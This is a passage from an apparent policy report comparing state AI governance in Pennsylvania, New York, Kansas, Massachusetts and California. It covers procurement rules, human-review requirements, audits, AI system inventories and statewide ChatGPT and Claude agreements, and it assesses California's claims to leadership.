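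In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* reported that 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, at a total cost of about $216,000 a year. Most of the other employees using AI had tools that cost the state nothing extra. State policy requires human involvement in AI-generated work and disclosure when a customer deals directly with AI. It also bars employees from entering personal, confidential or nonpublic information into AI tools. That ban presumably applies only to general-purpose tools, because the Department of Human Services uses AI to check whether documents clients upload are blurry or irrelevant.

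Pennsylvania has gone further than California in protecting employees. Its agreement with SEIU Local 668, a union representing 10,000 state workers, requires people to oversee, review and guide AI output. In a separate letter, Governor Shapiro promised not to adopt AI "with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees". He also agreed to include union-covered employees in future pilots, as Route Fifty reported in *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025). California requires only that a department's labor relations officer review the risk assessment.

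Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in the Inquirer whether the people reviewing AI output have enough training to spot subtle errors. The pilot can't show whether they do, because participants could only report the mistakes they noticed.

### New York's policy for all AI

New York's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) issued *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* on January 8, 2024. The policy covered machine learning and computer vision as well as generative AI, but only in systems that could "directly impact the public". A system met this test if it would control or meaningfully influence an outcome such as a hiring decision or someone's eligibility for benefits. Each agency decided whether a system qualified, in consultation with ITS.

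The policy therefore covered a benefits-fraud score but not a grammar checker, the reverse of California's rules. The housing-aid chatbot would come under both.

Before adopting a new AI system, a New York agency needed approval from its leadership, including its ethics officer. It also had to assess the risks of any system that could directly affect the public. Staff had to make the final decisions that affected the public, and the policy banned "automated final decision systems." California's closest rule requires a person to verify the output of moderate- and high-risk GenAI.

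New York had no standard notice for bidders and no fixed risk scale. Agencies had to follow the state's security procedures, and the policy referred them to the NIST framework for the rest. Agencies that relied on ITS for support also had to request a technical consultation when they considered an AI system. An agency could ask ITS for an exception if it needed to depart from the policy "to support a business function". This exception was about as loose as the federal waivers under M-24-10, and ITS did not have to publish the exceptions it granted.

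### The 2025 audit

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the policy in April 2025. The audit covered the Office for the Aging, the Department of Corrections and Community Supervision, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Department of Transportation. The legal blog NYPPL reprinted the announcement as *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second* (2025).

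More than a year after issuing the policy, ITS still had no inventory of the state's AI and no way to check whether agencies had done their risk assessments properly. Only two sentences of the policy dealt with managing bias. None of the four agencies had reviewed its AI systems for accuracy, reliability and bias, or trained employees on the risk of errors and bias.

The individual cases were more troubling than the gaps in the policy:

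- The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but did not measure its error rate, although a mistake could lead to an unwarranted investigation.
- The Office for the Aging gave older people a talking companion device and did not know that the policy applied. The only human oversight came from the person using it.
- The DMV had exempted its facial recognition software from its own AI oversight because it did not consider the software to be AI, even though the state's definition included computer vision.

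ITS replied that it was reviewing the recommendations, considering improvements and preparing training materials. The DMV generally disagreed with the findings but accepted the recommendations, and the other three agencies generally agreed. New York had just hired its first chief AI officer, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. In April 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul extended AI training to the entire state workforce of more than 100,000, as NYPPL reported in *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026).

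### What the LOADinG Act added

New York also has a statute on government AI, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act. Lawmakers have twice passed strong safeguards for the public under this law, then repealed them before they took effect.

Hochul signed the original act in December 2024. It required impact assessments and "meaningful human review" of certain automated decisions, and it protected state employees from displacement. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported that she signed a revision on February 14, 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, the revision repealed the review and assessment requirements but kept the main job protections. A second act, signed in December 2025, restored impact assessments and some human review, this time for every government agency in the state. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state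 technology law* (2026) removed both requirements again the following February.

The law still requires transparency in two areas. The February 2025 amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, requires ITS to publish an inventory of state agencies' AI systems every December 30, though it may withhold details for security reasons. State agencies must also disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and local governments and public universities must do so "to the extent feasible".

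New York's job protections have grown with each of the last two enactments and now cover most public employers in the state. AI may not cause employees to lose their positions, hours or wages, and employers may not transfer employees' existing duties to an AI system. These protections expire on July 1, 2028. They are much stronger than Pennsylvania's, which rest on an agreement with one union and a governor's letter.

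The ban on transferring duties is broadly worded, and the Manhattan Institute argues that it stops AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now do. But the institute notes that the law defines AI systems as only those that directly affect the public, so agencies could probably still automate much of their back-office work. It has found no formal disputes under the law so far.

### New York's first inventory

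ITS published New York's first inventory on December 30, 2025. The *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (State of New York, 2025) lists each system's agency, vendor, product and purpose, which gives the public more information than California's confidential risk assessments do. But Zou found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026) that the inventory covers only 19 systems at 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies.

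The list includes the companion device but not the DMV's facial recognition software, even though the Comptroller had recommended that the DMV review it with ITS. The State Police do not appear on the list. Agencies could ask to keep a system off the public list for privacy or safety reasons, and ITS has not disclosed how many asked. Some gaps may therefore be deliberate, but ITS also warned that it had not independently validated the entries.

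ITS revised its policy in March 2025 and again in June 2026. The latest version narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" and dropped a requirement for some agencies to carry out risk assessments with ITS. Zou reported that agencies now do these assessments largely on their own. California has also cut back central review, but only for lower-risk tools.

### Kansas

On May 19, 2026, Kansas's Information Technology Executive Council (ITEC) replaced the state's generative AI policy with its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers all AI and binds executive branch agencies. The policy distinguishes internal use, such as an employee's research or drafting, from external use, where a system interacts with the public or helps decide matters such as eligibility and enforcement. A fraud score would therefore count as external use even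 if only investigators saw it.

For internal work, knowledgeable employees must review the output, or check it periodically if they cannot review it in real time. They may not base a decision on AI alone. For external work, agencies must make specific people accountable and ensure that those people can intervene in time. Agencies must also label official communications that AI has substantially written, and bots must identify themselves.

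Kansas requires contractors to disclose their use of AI in every new, amended or renewed contract, whereas California lets bidders leave out uses with no material impact. Kansas contractors must also attest that they will not keep or share the state's prompts and output, or train outside models on them, without permission.

Kansas has no risk scale and does not require central approval before a purchase. The head of each agency is responsible for compliance. Agencies must record "significant" AI uses in an inventory, but the policy does not define "significant" or require agencies to publish the inventory. Some of the conditions on sensitive data may also be hard to meet together, because agencies must log interactions with the AI but automatically delete what an outside user has entered as soon as the system has finished with it.

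The policy has specific rules for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human input. Agencies must define what such a system may do and prevent it from acting beyond that without supervision.

### Massachusetts

Massachusetts has tighter central control over purchases than California. The *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), issued by the state's technology office (EOTSS), requires executive branch agencies to get the state chief technology officer's approval before buying any generative AI product, whatever the risk. EOTSS may also review contracts for other software that includes generative features. But the policy has no equivalent of California's risk ratings or list of minimum safeguards, so the review depends heavily on what the chief technology officer asks.

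On February 13, 2026, Governor Maura Healey announced that Massachusetts would offer ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 executive branch employees. Government Technology reported that the state chose OpenAI through a competitive process and would start with staff at the Executive Office of Technology Services and Security. In August 2026, the state's *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* still described a small pilot, with wider access to follow over several months.

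Massachusetts state employees may choose whether to use the state's AI assistant, and they remain responsible for the result. They may use it only for state business and only through the account the state assigns. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* explains that the state logs activity for security and compliance, and that what employees type does not train public models. In October 2026, officials were still defending the safety of residents' data against advocates' concerns, as Smith reported in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (2026).

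The assistant could also make the state's labeling rule harder to follow. Agencies must conspicuously label generative AI content and say how they reviewed and edited it. One of the policy's sample labels reproduces the prompt. Agencies can do this for an occasional report, but much less easily for every email that thousands of employees draft with ChatGPT. Kansas avoids the problem by not requiring public disclosure of internal use.

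California now has its own statewide agreement, which OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* on December 4, 2026. The agreement makes ChatGPT available to state and local agencies, but state agencies will still need to assess the risks of how they use it.

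## Did California lead, and have its rules worked?

California was among the first states with formal rules for buying generative AI, but Connecticut, Kansas and Washington State had acted on government AI before Governor Newsom signed his order. There is little evidence that other governments copied California's forms or contract terms. The results of California's generative AI rules are mostly unknown because the state publishes almost nothing about the assessments. A separate law on high-risk decision systems has led to public reports, but the first missed software that agencies had used for years.

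### The claims

The governor's office makes the broadest claims about California's leadership. In April 2025 the Governor of California (2025) said the state was "leading in the effort to implement AI and other technologies" in its operations. The office went further in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which announced a group of new laws that September. Most of those laws regulate AI outside state government, so they are poor evidence that California leads in governing its own agencies. For example, they limit how employers can use AI to discipline workers and ban the removal of digital watermarks.

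Three news organizations and a privacy group were more careful and did not say that California was first. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news site, called California "one of the first states with formal rules" for departments that buy AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *California Issues AI Guidelines for Procurement, Government Use* (2024) and an Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) made similar claims. The privacy group EPIC, in *California Issues New Generative AI Procurement Guidelines* (2024), described the guidelines as "some of the first state efforts" of their kind.

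Pennsylvania also claimed to be first, calling its ChatGPT pilot "first-in-the-nation" in January 2024. Both claims could be true, because Pennsylvania was referring to employees using a product, while California's admirers were referring to rules.

Leading could mean acting first, setting stricter rules for agencies than other governments do, being copied, or getting better results. California's record is strongest on the first two, though its claim to each needs qualifying.

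### Who acted first

| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Connecticut | Law requiring an inventory of state agencies' AI and policies on buying and using it |
| July 2023 | Kansas | Generative AI policy for the executive branch |
| August 2023 | Washington State | Interim guidelines on generative AI |
| September 6, 2023 | California | Executive order calling for generative AI guidelines |
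| September 20, 2023 | Pennsylvania | Executive order on generative AI |
| October 13, 2023 | California | Law requiring an inventory of high-risk decision systems |
| November 1, 2023 | OMB | Draft of M-24-10 |
| January 8, 2024 | New York | Policy on AI that could directly affect the public |
| March 21, 2024 | California | Generative AI guidelines |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB | Final M-24-10 |

California's order came two weeks before Pennsylvania's, but it mostly told departments to write rules. Those rules came out six months later, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024). By then, Kansas's policy was about eight months old. California issued its rules a week before the federal government issued its final policy, although OMB had published a draft long before.

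It is unclear whether California first released its risk form in January or March 2024. The edition published in March gives that month as the first release, but the California Department of Technology gave January in later editions. Connecticut, Kansas and Washington had acted before either date.

California has a better claim to being the first to combine a notice to bidders, a risk form and review by a central department, all specifically for generative AI. Its March 2024 guidelines had all three, and none of the earlier documents in the table appears to.

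### The Claude agreement

The governor's office made a more specific claim on June 29, 2026, in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). It said that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, would be the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies and to cities and counties. Agencies that buy Claude get a 50% discount, free training and technical help. The California Department of Technology also called the agreement "first-of-its-kind" in *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026).

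This is plausible as a claim about California. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) described Claude more narrowly, as the first such tool available to all state agencies through the state's new IT services portal. The lead was short, however, because Poppy, an assistant that state employees had built using Claude and other models, was due to begin its statewide rollout in July.

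California was certainly not the first state to arrange for its workforce to use a commercial AI assistant. Massachusetts had already chosen ChatGPT for its workforce, and some of Pennsylvania's staff had used it since 2024. California's agreement differs because it offers a discount that agencies can choose to use and includes local governments. Whether it is the first of its kind in the country depends on how one defines the "kind".

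By August the Governor of California (2026) was describing Claude as the first such tool "available to all state employees". That overstates the agreement, under which employees can use Claude only if their agency buys access.

The choice of company was more unusual than the discount. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) noted that the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the kind of designation Newsom had ordered state officials to review three months earlier. StateScoop reported that the state would evaluate each use of Claude under its AI policies. Maxwell found that the state had released no estimate of the agreement's cost or savings.

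### How tightly the rules bind

California's 2024 guidelines made the notice to bidders mandatory from the start, although the state introduced them as "best practices and parameters". The state also requires agencies to assess even a generative grammar checker before buying it, a requirement few other governments impose.

Other governments have been stricter on some points. For example, Massachusetts approves every generative AI purchase centrally, and New York's 2024 policy banned fully automated final decisions.

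California's Legislature considered a similar limit in 2026. Senate Bill 1248 would have barred state employees from using an automated decision system as the sole basis for a decision. The bill died in the appropriations process in May, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. Four months later, Newsom signed a law that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone.

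The risk scale has also loosened in at least one respect. In June 2024, the California Department of Technology listed decisions affecting benefit claims as high-risk. In its 2025 edition, the department rated assessing eligibility for housing or income assistance as moderate risk, unless the tool also handles personal or confidential data.

### Whether others copied California

New York's policy and OMB's draft came out before California's guidelines, so neither could have copied them. Kansas and Massachusetts adopted their current policies later, and Kansas's rule that contractors must disclose AI resembles California's notice to bidders. But Kansas was regulating generative AI before California was, and two governments worried about undisclosed AI in contracts could easily write similar rules independently.

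Shared sources explain some of the other similarities. California and New York both refer agencies to the NIST framework. The 2024 edition of California's form also drew on two White House documents, so in that case the federal government influenced California. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in passing that California's guidelines "follow the trend" of high-level requirements spreading across the states, which suggests that California joined a trend already under way.

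Better evidence of influence would be another state's policy that cites form SIMM 5305-F or reuses California's contract language, but no clear example appears to be public. Officials may have borrowed ideas privately or without credit. The evidence for Pennsylvania's influence is stronger, because North Carolina's treasurer openly modeled a ChatGPT pilot on Pennsylvania's.

### No high-risk systems, then six

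The best public evidence on how California oversees its own AI comes from a law separate from the generative AI rules. Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, requires CDT to inventory state agencies' high-risk automated decision systems and report on the inventory to the Legislature every year.

Under the law, an automated decision system uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The law excludes the University of California, the Legislature, the courts and most boards, according to the text in Justia's *2024 California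 Code* (2024).

The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells agencies to report under the law even if they have already submitted the generative AI form, because the two define high risk differently. For example, a statistical fraud score can be high-risk under the law even though it doesn't generate anything. The form classifies a writing assistant as high-risk if it processes confidential records, even if it plays no part in decisions about people.

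For its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to 204 agencies. It received 198 responses, and no agency reported a high-risk system.

The claim that the state had no such systems was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025) reported that the corrections department used a program called COMPAS to score prisoners. In the winter of 2020, the Employment Development Department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software gave applicants fraud scores. About 600,000 of those claims were later confirmed as legitimate. Legislative staff had also estimated that a bill requiring risk assessments of similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that the state was using some.

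Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, replied that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. He could not fully explain the cost estimates but suggested that agencies might be considering future systems that did not meet the law's definition at the time.

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 and covered 2025. It lists six systems in use:

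| System | Agency | Use | Check or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Identifies prisoners' needs and helps place them in rehabilitation programs | Staff can override the result |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | Appeals of automated scores go to the county that reported the criminal record |
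| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | Parole agents can override it if they give reasons |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment | A person reviews flagged work before any discipline |
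| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Rates the fraud risk of unemployment claims | Staff review the output; claimants can appeal to a judge |

The inventory also includes a cannabis packaging analyzer that was still in development and a discontinued university experiment that used a language model to screen job applications.

Most of the six were not new. Johnson noted that Corrections had used COMPAS for at least a decade. CDT said the list was longer because its review was more thorough and included meeting with agencies and questioning them about their systems.

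This explanation is only partly convincing. CDT says it interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems. Those interviews could lead to a system's removal from the list, and six agencies did withdraw seven systems with CDT's agreement. But the interviews could not reveal a system at an agency that had answered "no". CDT did let agencies add systems after the deadline, which may have helped. It seems more likely that the corrections and employment departments read the law differently the second time, perhaps because of the publicity.

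The withdrawals themselves look mostly reasonable. One system was a cybersecurity tool, and two others informed general transportation research.

Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law criticized the law in a 2026 CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*. They had requested the data behind the first report and received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They also named two systems still missing from the second report. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health program for low-income people. Agencies face no penalty for leaving a system out.

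Copeland and Glaberson also argued that transparency laws are bound to fail because they accept automated decisions and build a bureaucracy around them. The evidence for this claim is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists called California "a cautionary example" but thought that federal inventories showed the idea could work with enough technical staff and attention. The second report also contained useful information for the public. Prisoners can now learn, for instance, that the highest score on the static risk assessment bars them from community reentry programs, and that the corrections department cannot change an automated score.

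### What is known about the generative AI rules

None of the six systems in use appears to generate content, so the generative AI rules would not have governed them. When the guidelines came out, CalMatters warned that they did not address harmful kinds of AI the state had used in the past.

The inventory shows that at least one agency followed the generative AI procedure before releasing a tool. The Department of Cannabis Control's cannabis analyzer uses an OpenAI model to check whether packaging might appeal to children. The department completed a generative AI risk assessment, which CDT reviewed. It also compared the tool's answers with its inspectors' on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results", though the report gives no error rate.

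One case is little evidence of how CDT has handled the others. CalMatters asked CDT for its separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the department declined, and its chief information security officer called disclosure an unnecessary security risk. The public does not know how many tools CDT has reviewed, how often it has demanded changes, or whether it has ever stopped a purchase. CDT could publish those totals without revealing how any system is protected.

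AskCA, an assistant for residents, could provide better evidence. Newsom introduced it on September 9, 2026 (*Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA*, 2026). It answers questions about state and local services, organized around events such as losing a home in a disaster or looking for work. The Office of Data and Innovation built it with Claude, and CDT provided security support.

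Early testers of AskCA included more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, about a dozen job seekers and more than 100 other users. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, designed tests to check whether AskCA uses legitimate government sources and answers accurately. Stanford University's RegLab is helping to measure its performance. Both organizations are partners in the project, so their work is not an outside audit, though it is more independent than a vendor's own testing.

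No accuracy results or risk rating for AskCA appear to be public. It should probably rate as high risk on California's scale, because questions about lost homes and jobs will often include personal information. Like the housing chatbot, it would have trouble meeting the human verification requirement. The state was still recruiting testers when it announced, three weeks ahead, that a job-matching feature built on AskCA would go live on its careers website on September 30.
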